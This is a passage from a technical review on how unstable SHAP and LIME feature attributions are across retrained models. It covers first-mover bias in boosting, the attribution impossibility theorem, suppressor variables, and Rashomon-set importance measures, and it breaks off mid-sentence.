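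The predictions of the two lasso models have a correlation of 0.99, yet marginal SHAP attributes everything to feature 1 in one model and everything to feature 2 in the other. The feature ranking also reverses under ridge, but the attributions hardly change, so comparing only ranks would make the three methods look equally unstable. None of the methods uses a random seed, so retraining on the same rows would change nothing.

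A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of rows and usually considers a random selection of features at each split, so some trees rely on feature 1 and others on feature 2. If each of 400 trees picked one of the two by coin toss, the split would typically be about 210 to 190. The forest's attributions to the two features would then differ by only about 10%, and by less with more trees. But all the trees draw on the same training table, so if one feature predicts better in that table, more than half of them may rely on it.

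### First-mover bias in boosting

Boosted trees can't average out their choices in this way, because each new tree is fitted to the residuals, the errors left by the earlier trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that fitting trees in sequence favours whichever of several correlated features the model happens to split on first. The first split removes part of the signal the features share, and the remaining errors then slightly favour the feature already in use. Over hundreds of trees, that feature builds up most of the credit.

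They illustrate the idea with a simplified form of boosting that fits a straight line to one feature at each step. Features A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is A plus noise. The first step uses A and, with a learning rate of 0.1, leaves a residual of 0.9 × A plus noise. The gain from a feature is its squared covariance with the residual, which is 0.81 for A and 0.66 for B. A's gain is 1.23 times B's, so the second step picks A again.

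However, A was already 1.23 times as useful as B before the first step, because the outcome depends on A alone. The example therefore doesn't show an advantage from going first. If the outcome depends equally on both features, as (A + B)/2 plus noise, both start with a covariance of 0.95. After a step on A, the residual has a covariance of 0.855 with A and 0.865 with B, so the next step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this linear version alternates between the features. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to thresholds, to splits that depend on earlier splits in the same tree, and to the random choice of columns for each tree. This explanation is plausible, but they don't derive it, so the evidence for first-mover bias is mainly experimental.

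The most direct experiment varies the number of trees. The data contain groups of five features with a correlation of 0.9 and equal true importance, so each feature should receive 20% of its group's credit. In a single boosted model, the share of the feature with the most credit rose steadily as the researchers added trees. That share stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among several independently trained models and averaged the attributions. This is consistent with the idea that a feature favored early in training gains more credit as training continues, but a longer sequence of trees also fits more noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

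### One model, one very large model or many

Caraker and colleagues also measured how stable feature rankings are across retraining. Their simulated data had 5,000 rows and ten groups of five features, and each group had a different true importance. They tested three procedures: explaining the best of 30 tuned models, explaining one very large model of about 15,000 trees, and averaging the attributions of 30 models trained with different seeds. They repeated each procedure 50 times and computed the average rank correlation between the resulting global SHAP importances.

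| Data | Best single model | One very large model | Average of 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated, no correlation | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 |
| simulated with curves and interactions, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.857 |
| breast cancer, 30 features | 0.376 | not reported | 0.862 |
| superconductors, 81 features | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 |
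| Californian house prices, 8 features | 0.969 | not reported | 0.977 |

The first two rows make single models look more reliable than they are. A procedure that put the ten groups in the right order but randomly shuffled the five features within each group would still have an average rank correlation of 0.99 between two runs. The overlap between the top five features shows the differences more clearly. At a feature correlation of 0.9, it was 0.92 for the average of 30 models, about 0.55 for the best single model and about 0.43 for the very large one. The true top five all belong to one group, so a single model often ranked some of them below features from less important groups.

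The very large model's poor result is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than the paper suggests. Its rank correlation was 0.020 below the best single model's at a feature correlation of 0.9, but it was already 0.017 below with uncorrelated features, which share no signal. The very large model also predicted less accurately. The benefit of averaging depends much more clearly on correlation, growing from 0.003 with uncorrelated features to 0.020 at 0.9. This shows that correlation makes single models less stable, but averaging would remove this instability whether or not the first split caused it.

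The breast cancer figure of 0.376 shows how unstable a common workflow can be. Many columns in this dataset measure the size of cell nuclei in slightly different ways, and 21 pairs of features have a correlation above 0.9. All 50 repetitions used the same rows, but each searched for the best settings again, so the figure reflects changes in settings such as tree depth as well as changes in the random seed.

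For the simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the researchers crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds to separate the effects of data sampling and model choice. For the best single model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the sample of data for 38%. A confidence interval that covers only data sampling would therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

### Why no fixed ranking can match every model

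In a second paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that better engineering can't remove all of this instability. They define three desirable properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

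The theorem is that no ranking has all three properties if two of the models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. To prove this, suppose that feature j has the higher attribution in one model, feature k has the higher attribution in another, and a ranking has all three properties. Because the ranking is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say j. Because it is stable, it puts j first for both models. But a faithful ranking would have to put k first for the second model, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts k first.

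The proof shows that one fixed ranking can't match two rankings that disagree, which is hardly surprising. It assumes nothing about SHAP, trees or correlation. The result's practical importance depends on whether accurate models really do rank the features in opposite orders.

Two features j and k are perfectly interchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. In that case, swapping the two columns before they enter any model that relies more on j produces a new model that relies more on k and has exactly the same expected error. The two rent models, one using square metres and the other square feet, are such a pair.

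If the features are not quite interchangeable, reversing their order reduces accuracy, but the loss is smaller when they are correlated. Suppose the outcome is 1.1 × x_1 + 0.9 × x_2 plus noise, and both features have a variance of 1. A model with the coefficients swapped ranks feature 2 first. With a correlation of ρ, the swap adds 0.08 × (1 − ρ) to the mean squared error. This increase is 4% of the variance that the correct model explains if the features are independent, 1.3% at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.2% at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the swapped model would therefore belong to almost any Rashomon set.

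Correlation makes the ranking of two features unstable only when they are also about equally important. In 50 boosted models of the breast cancer data, two measures of nuclear size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. On a set of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. The borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important. The abstract's statement that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too broad, since it applies only to pairs of nearly equal importance.

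The theorem also applies to conditional SHAP. In the earlier example with two Gaussian features, conditional SHAP attributes 1.1 to x_1 and 0.9 to x_2 for the model 2·x_1, and it would give 0.9 and 1.1 for the mirror-image model 2·x_2. The two attributions differ much less than under marginal SHAP, but their order still reverses. The paper's experiment on this point used the SHAP library's "interventional" mode, which is marginal rather than conditional SHAP.

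The theorem matters for anyone who uses one model's ranking to describe the data or to predict how the next version will behave. It doesn't affect someone who only wants to know how one deployed model works, because that model has a single faithful ranking and retraining is irrelevant until someone replaces the model.

### How lopsided boosting becomes

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unevenly boosting should divide the credit, and these results need much stronger assumptions. One is that a feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits. Another concerns the number of splits itself. After the first feature has done its work, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of a correlated feature's variance is new information. The paper therefore assumes that for every split on the first feature, the model makes 1 − ρ² splits on the other. The ratio of their attributions is then

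1 / (1 − ρ²),

which is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.26 at 0.9.

The first of these values is close to what the researchers measured in trees with a single split, but the second is far too high. They explain the gap by noting that one split can't capture everything a feature offers. For a normally distributed feature, a split in the middle captures a fraction 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. They therefore replace the formula with 1 / (1 − αρ²) and estimate α from the data, which gives 0.60 for single-split trees. The table compares both formulas with the measured ratios of split counts in models of 100 trees:

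| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| original formula | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| corrected formula, α = 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| measured, one split per tree | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| measured, depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| measured, depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| measured, depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 |

For single-split trees, the corrected formula works at a correlation of 0.9 but underestimates the imbalance at 0.3. There it predicts a ratio of 1.06, while the measured ratio was 1.28 for single-split trees and 1.65 at depth 6. Some imbalance therefore exists even when the features share little information. The researchers didn't fit the formula for trees of depth 10, because most of the imbalance there doesn't depend on correlation.

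The proportionality assumption is also rough. The SHAP importance per split varied between features by about 35% of its average in single-split trees and by 66% at depth 6, so Caraker and colleagues call the ratios order-of-magnitude predictions. They checked the theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes the deductions reliable but can't establish that real boosted trees satisfy the assumptions. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

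The paper also gives ratios for other learners. For random forests, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For the lasso, the researchers argue that it is infinite at any positive correlation because the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. This claim is too strong, as the lasso with a weaker penalty in the first example shows. The researchers tested neither prediction in that paper.

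### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at all pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

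Changing the seed mattered only because each tree used a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns. The paper wrongly describes 80% row sampling as XGBoost's default. Without sampling, all 50 models in a test gave identical rankings, as in Thackshanaramana's test of different seeds. The short program that the paper offers to practitioners also omits sampling, so it would train 25 identical models and show no instability.

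Random sampling during training is common, but changing the training data can also produce a different model. In another test, the researchers fixed the seed, turned sampling off and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows. They found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when they sampled within training. A company that retrains a deterministic model every month on new data can therefore see its rankings change too.

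A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes the figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changed. Datasets with many features have more pairs that could qualify, which probably explains part of the jump from 35% to 93%.

The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate because, with 20 models, a pair with a true disagreement rate of 10% crosses the threshold only about a third of the time. But checking many pairs could make the estimate too high. A pair with a true rate of 5%, which shouldn't count as unstable, crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 29 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. The true share could therefore be above or below 68%.

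Some of the paper's other figures reflect changes in the data as well as retraining. In the main breast cancer experiment, each seed also changed the train-test split, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. When all models used the same split, the number fell to 102.

Retraining matters more when it affects the top-ranked features. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, five income features, such as salary and bonus, had a correlation of 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

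### Neural networks with new seeds

A neural network starts from random weights, so retraining it can change its attributions even when no rows or columns are sampled. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that 40% to 60% of the most important units in a model's explanations differed between seeds.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested SHAP on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on a larger network that detects fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays. They retrained each model with a new seed and, for some of the digit networks, also changed the order of the training images or the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. They then trained a simple classifier to guess which of two models had produced a given set of SHAP values. If it guesses correctly with a frequency of M, the consistency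 of the explanations is

1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|,

so random guessing gives 1 and perfect guessing gives 0. The individual digit networks scored between 0 and 0.07, and the X-ray network scored 0.33. A support vector machine trained on the digits scored 0.94.

This measure is very strict. Suppose one network always gives a pixel an attribution of 0.50 and another always gives it 0.51. The classifier can separate them every time, so the consistency is 0, although no user would notice the difference. We can conclude from the scores that retraining left systematic traces in the explanations, but not how large the changes were. The support vector machine's high score is also less impressive because its training has essentially one solution for a given set of rows, so a new seed should hardly matter. Watson and colleagues didn't test it on new rows.

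Later studies used measures that are easier to interpret. Müller and colleagues studied networks that differ only in their starting weights, and *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) examines SHAP rankings of biological molecules. In the 2025 study, some molecules ranked near the top in one training run fell to the bottom in another. Yet a simpler model trained on the selected molecules performed about equally well each time, which suggests that the different selections carried much the same information.

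Two comparisons separate the effect of retraining from noise in the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) finds that changing the network's seed altered feature importance far more than changing the seed of the explainer, which used counterfactuals. Caraker and colleagues found something similar with KernelSHAP on the breast cancer data. Across 20 networks, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. When they explained a single network 20 times with new background rows, 11% were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200. Changing the test rows may account for some of the 87%, but the gap is too large for that to be the main cause.

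Researchers have also studied which random choice in training matters most. Watson and colleagues saw little difference between changing the seed, the order of the data and the dropout rate, but nearly all their networks scored close to zero, so there was little room for a difference to appear. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that new starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the leading features more than reshuffling the data or changing the dropout did. That study used gradient-based and related methods rather than SHAP or LIME, but much of the difference probably comes from the networks themselves.

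The freight study by Balfaqih and Arief includes both neural networks and other models trained on the same data. Over 20 rounds of training, the top five SHAP features had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.92, while the two tree ensembles averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Each round also used a new split of the data, so these figures reflect the effect of the split as well as the seed. Boosting was about as stable as the forest here, so first-mover bias doesn't make boosted trees less stable than random forests on every dataset.

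## What attributions reveal about the data

Many researchers train a model, explain it with SHAP or LIME, and present the leading features as findings about customers, patients or markets. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is in business research. Of more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME, 150 used one of them to explain a model, and 42% of those 150 drew conclusions about the data. A later version covers 181 papers and reports 42.5%.

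Some of these papers treat the sign of an attribution as the direction of an effect, and others treat its size as the feature's importance in the world. Park and Kim, for example, used SHAP to say which smartphone features customers prefer, and Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda used it to tell hotel managers what drives guest satisfaction. Berger recommended combining a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary linear regression.

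### From the world to the explanation

Such conclusions depend on a chain of steps. Some process in the world produces the outcomes, a table records part of it, a model learns from the table, and SHAP or LIME summarises the model. To say something about the process, a researcher needs all of the following:

- The table contains the features that matter, for the right population.
- The model has learned how the outcome depends on the features, and not only how to predict it.
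- The attributions describe the model correctly.
- The reader interprets the attributions as what they measure.

If the data lack a relevant column, an attribution can be correct for the model but wrong about how a feature affects the outcome. Suppose landlords set rents at 200 + 10 × size − 20 × distance, and flats are on average one kilometre further out for every extra 10 square metres. If the table leaves out distance, the best linear model has a coefficient of 8 euros per square metre. SHAP then attributes +160 euros to the size of the 80-square-metre flat, which is correct for this model, but a tenant who wanted 20 square metres more at the same distance would pay 200 euros more.

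Even with complete data, an accurate model and a correct explanation may not show how the phenomenon works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) considers two common checks: reliability, which means that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the model. It argues that neither shows whether the model works as the phenomenon does. For example, at a correlation of 0.9, the earlier model with two swapped coefficients loses almost no accuracy and SHAP describes it correctly, but the model ranks the two features in the wrong order.

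SHAP and LIME were designed to explain a model's predictions, not to guarantee that the explanations also hold for the data. For some purposes, explaining the model is better than describing the data. In the newsgroup example, the classifier relied on message headers, and an explanation that showed which words really distinguish the two groups would have hidden this.

### Comparing attributions with known effects

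Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with known marginal effects to test how well attributions match the truth. A marginal effect is the change in the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The true relationship was always linear, because a method that fails on a linear relationship is unlikely to succeed on anything more complex. They checked whether the attributions had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones.

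SHAP and LIME often failed these tests, even on the signs. The results were worse with more features, with correlated features and with less accurate models. But high accuracy didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving the model all the relevant features and making them independent.

For SHAP, much of this follows from the definition. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution is w_j (x_j − mean of x_j), so it has the same sign as the effect w_j only when the feature is above its average. For a symmetric feature, that is half of all rows, even if the model is perfect and the SHAP values are exact. Ranking features by attribution would also often give the wrong order. If two independent normal features have the same variance and coefficients of 2 and 1, the first has the larger absolute attribution in only 70% of rows.

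Ragodos and colleagues make the same diagnosis. Their simplest correction is to divide each SHAP value by (x_j − mean of x_j), which recovers the coefficient when the model is linear. A user can also plot a feature's attributions against its values. For a linear model, the points lie on a line whose slope is the coefficient, so the plot shows the right direction even though half of the individual attributions don't. The researchers switched off binning in LIME, so bin edges can't explain its poor results, but increasing some of its other settings helped considerably.

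The current version of the study uses 81 simulated datasets and includes a test with ten models per dataset. One of 20 features ranked first in one model's explanation and 11th in another's. Since the data have only one true ranking, at least one explanation must be wrong about the data, even if both are right about their models. Ragodos and colleagues suggest checking whether several models agree. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right about the data, because models can share a mistake. For example, ten linear models trained without the distance column would all understate the effect of size.

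In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino blame the assumption that features are independent, which SHAP, LIME and two other popular methods share. They simulated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome that was a linear combination of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few much stronger correlations, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and repeated the simulation 500 times.

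With independent features, all the methods recovered the true order of the top ten features almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

The independence assumption probably isn't the whole cause. A linear regression on 50,000 rows should estimate most coefficients closely despite such correlations. Marginal SHAP then ranks standardised features by those coefficients, whether or not the features are correlated. For the flexible models, a likelier cause is that training shifts credit between correlated features. Conditional SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", wouldn't restore the order of the coefficients either, because it is designed to spread credit over correlated features.

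The near-perfect results with independent features don't necessarily contradict Ragodos and colleagues, who scored explanations of single predictions, while Cickovic and Serafino compared overall rankings. In the example with coefficients of 2 and 1, the features are in the wrong order in 30% of rows, but averaging absolute attributions over many rows gives the right order. Global rankings can therefore track real effects when the model is accurate, the features are nearly independent and there is plenty of data. Researchers rarely know in advance that all these conditions hold, so Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

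### Features that help without being related to the outcome

A feature can also receive a large attribution even if it is uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose a clinic wants to predict the weight of patients who use wheelchairs from two features, the combined weight of patient and chair and the weight of the chair alone. Heavier patients don't tend to have heavier chairs, so the chair's weight doesn't help predict the patient's weight by itself. The best model still uses it, because the patient's weight is the combined weight minus the chair's. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because including it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

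The table shows the SHAP values for two patients who both weigh 75 kilograms. For conditional SHAP, we assume normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 kilograms for patients and 5 for chairs.

| Chair and value function | Combined weight | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kg chair, marginal | +15 | −10 |
| 25 kg chair, conditional | +8.5 | −3.5 |
| 8 kg chair, marginal | −2 | +7 |
| 8 kg chair, conditional | +1.7 | +3.3 |

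The values in each row add up to +5, the difference between this patient's weight and the average. The marginal values correctly describe the model, which does subtract the chair's weight. But someone who read them as findings about patients would conclude that people with heavy wheelchairs weigh less. Conditional SHAP reduces the chair's attribution but doesn't eliminate it.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats such attributions as false positives. Its example is a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel out noise. An explanation may highlight both regions, and a doctor could mistake the unaffected one for part of the disease.

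For linear models, an older remedy called the Pattern method replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the wheelchair example, this gives 100 for the combined weight and 0 for the chair. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to other models with PatternLocal. It fits a local surrogate, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across the training rows near the explained one.

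One test of the attribution method PatternLocal uses an outcome that depends only on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two of the model's input features each mix one signal with a disturbance, and a third contains only the disturbance. In 2,500 simulated cases, LIME and KernelSHAP both gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also reduced false positives on images whose relevant pixels were known.

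However, the proof that PatternLocal gives the third feature exactly zero uses covariances from the whole dataset, so it doesn't hold for every local weighting. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so PatternLocal returns roughly the surrogate's own coefficients, including the suppressor's.

Whether the chair's attribution is a mistake depends on the question. If the clinic stopped recording chair weights, the best model would explain 80% of the variation in patients' weights instead of all of it. The column is therefore worth keeping, even though it has no correlation with patients' weights.

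### Reading an attribution as a response

Readers can also misunderstand the model itself if they assume that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, SHAP values can't reliably show whether it would.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the sum rule. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem applies to SHAP, which meets both conditions, but not to LIME, which isn't complete.

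A single feature is enough to show the problem. Let x take values evenly between −1 and 1, and compare three models at x = 0.5:

- Model A outputs x.
- Model B outputs 1 + 3x if x is below zero, and 1 − x otherwise.
- Model C outputs the absolute value of x.

| Model | Prediction at 0.5 | Average prediction | SHAP value | Prediction at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
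| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP value, but increasing x moves their outputs in opposite directions. Models A and C respond identically for all positive values of x but have different SHAP values. Model C's SHAP value is zero even though x affects its output, so a value of zero doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found this misreading in a study of clinical trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

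The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be continuous around the explained value, and some background rows must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks can. The class then contains a model for every combination of local behaviour and attribution, including pairs like A and B. Any rule that uses SHAP values to distinguish rising models from falling ones therefore has guaranteed success rates for the two kinds that add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

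This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x with a random a, they show that the attribution at x = 1 can have the wrong sign for a quarter to a half of the models. With n = 2 and suitable background data with mean zero, the share is about 30%.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether SHAP values could predict if raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and if such changes would make the output vary more than changes to 80% of other features did. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. But LIME drew its samples from a narrow distribution around the explained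 row, so this result is weak evidence about its default settings, which are much less local.

The SHAP values are still correct, because the prediction is 0.5 above the average in both model A and model B. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which we can calculate the slope from a feature's SHAP value and the feature's distance from its average. For other models, a user can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

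### How much an explanation narrows down the model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the prediction. They start with the set of all functions the model might be, given what the reader knows about it. The prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative if the prediction and explanation together leave a less complex set of functions than the prediction alone.

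The complexity measure is how well the set can fit random labels. For n random inputs x_1, …, x_n and labels σ_1, …, σ_n that are each +1 or −1 by coin toss, the Rademacher complexity of a set F is

R_n(F) = E[ largest value of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) over all f in F ].

If the explanation leaves this number unchanged, the remaining functions can still fit random labels as well as before.

Günther and colleagues prove that a marginal SHAP explanation is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Apart from the average prediction, the SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's outputs for rows that share at least one feature value with that input. With continuous features, almost no other row shares an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the same SHAP values by matching the outputs for those few rows and the average prediction, while predicting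 almost anything for the other rows.

The same holds for additive models in which each feature contributes through its own tree of unlimited depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution in an additive model exactly. But it recovers the contribution only at the explained value, and a deep tree's output can be quite different at the next value.

SHAP explanations become informative if the depth of the trees is limited and n is large enough. The proof needs at least 2^K inputs for trees of depth K, which is 8 for a depth of 3 but more than a million for a depth of 20. Neither theorem shows whether explanations of actual models are useful. The negative one is about trees with no depth limit, but real trees always have one, since a tree can't have more leaves than it has training rows. The positive one proves only that the complexity falls, and the fall could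 be tiny.

Both theorems assume exact SHAP values, and how informative those values are depends on what the reader knows about the model. The same SHAP values for a shallow tree are informative to someone who knows its maximum depth, but not to someone who knows only that it is a tree. SHAP can run without information about the model's class, but the reader needs that information to conclude much from the SHAP values.

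*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should supply some of this missing information. Its card for SHAP in medical diagnosis shows several explanations, how stable they are, and whether they connect to the prediction, which they can do only if the model has no strong interactions.

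### Measures designed for questions about data

SHAP's value function averages predictions and never uses the true outcomes, so SHAP can't distinguish a useful feature from one that the model uses by mistake. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced a measure that can, called SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Its value function, up to a constant, is

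v(S) = −E[ ℓ( f_S(X), Y ) ],

where Y is the true outcome, ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, and f_S(X) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley values of this game add up to the model's total improvement over always giving its average prediction, as *iSAGE* (2023) explains.

Suppose an outcome is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and an overfitted model predicts 0.5 × x, where x is an unrelated normal feature with the same mean and variance. The global SHAP importance of x is 0.4, which correctly reflects that the model uses it. But the model's mean squared error is 1.25, compared with 1 for always giving its average prediction, zero. The SAGE value of x is therefore −0.25, which means the feature makes the model's predictions worse.

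SAGE still describes one particular model, and it has to fill in missing features just as SHAP does. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that correlation with important features can lead SAGE to credit features that the model doesn't use. It also argues that SAGE gives most features some importance, which makes the list of important features unmanageable. Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score to decide which features to keep, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

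*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines importance without reference to any fitted model. It sets v(S) to the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the features in S. Two columns that contain the same information, such as square metres and square feet, therefore get equal importance, whichever one a given model uses. The machine-learning model only helps to estimate this importance, so two good learning algorithms should give similar answers. Williamson and Feng did get similar answers from different algorithms when they measured which features predict deaths in hospital.

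Because their measure is a property of the population, they can also compute confidence intervals for it and test whether a feature's importance is zero. Estimating v(S) requires solving a separate prediction problem for every set of features. To reduce the computation, they sample sets, and they prove that it is enough to sample a number of sets proportional to the number of rows.

In the wheelchair example, combined weight alone explains 80% of the variation in patients' weights, the chair alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The Shapley values are therefore ½ (0.8 + 1) = 0.9 for the combined weight and ½ (0 + 0.2) = 0.1 for the chair. The chair, a suppressor, still gets some credit because the measure reflects how much a feature helps to predict the outcome. A researcher who wants to know which features are related to the outcome on their own, or which ones cause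 it, needs a different analysis.

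## Explaining several accurate models together

If accurate models give different explanations, a researcher can train several models and study how their explanations differ instead of picking one model. The researcher can summarise the explanations in different ways, each of which leaves out some information.

Suppose a lender has three equally accurate models, and each of them puts one applicant's risk of default 20 percentage points above the average. SHAP divides these points as follows:

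| | Debt | Income | Savings | Age | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 | debt, savings, income, age |
| Model B | 5 | 11 | 3 | 1 | income, debt, savings, age |
| Model C | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | debt, savings, income, age |
| Range | 5 to 9 | 4 to 11 | 3 to 7 | 1 | |
| Average | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 1 | debt, income, savings, age |

The ranges show that the models disagree most about income, but not which values belong to the same model. Because the ranges for debt and savings overlap, a reader might wrongly conclude that savings outranks debt in some model.

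A partial order keeps only the comparisons on which all the models agree. Here debt ranks above savings, and debt, income and savings all rank above age. This ranks four of the six pairs but leaves income unranked against debt and savings. The partial order ignores the sizes of the attributions, so it would be the same if income led by half a point in model B instead of six points.

The average ranks every pair of features, but none of the three models ranks the features in that order. The average also depends on how many models of each kind are included. If the lender adds a second model identical to B, the average for income rises to 7.5 and the average for debt falls to 6.75, so income ranks first. The ranges and the partial order stay the same.

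### Ranges over a whole Rashomon set

Three models may not show how far explanations can differ. Fisher and colleagues therefore look for the extremes among all models in a Rashomon set. The inputs are a dataset, a model class, a loss function, a reference model and a margin of error. Their measure of importance is model reliance, which uses the true outcomes, unlike SHAP:

model reliance = expected loss after scrambling the feature / expected loss before.

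Scrambling gives each row the feature's value from another row. A reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and 1 means that the loss doesn't change. Reliance can fall below 1 if a model uses the feature in the wrong direction. The calculation also works for a group of features scrambled together, such as sex and its proxies.

The output is the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among the models in the set, a range that Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance. If the lowest value is well above 1, every accurate model in the class relies substantially on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, none of them relies on it much.

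They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Since they couldn't inspect the program, they fitted flexible models to its scores and calculated how much a good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This assumes that at least one good imitation relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

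Reporting a separate range for each feature hides trade-offs between features, as the lender's table showed. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) keep each model's values together. They represent each model in the Rashomon set as a point whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each feature, and the points form a cloud. Because a cloud in many dimensions is hard to picture, they plot it two features at a time. A downward slope means that, among good models, those that rely more on one feature rely less on the other.

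For linear models, the cloud depends only on variances and covariances. Suppose the outcome is x_1 + x_2 plus noise, all three with a variance of 1, and the Rashomon set contains every linear model whose mean squared error is at most 5% above the best. If we measure reliance as the increase in error after scrambling, a linear model with coefficients β_1 and β_2 has a reliance on feature 1 of

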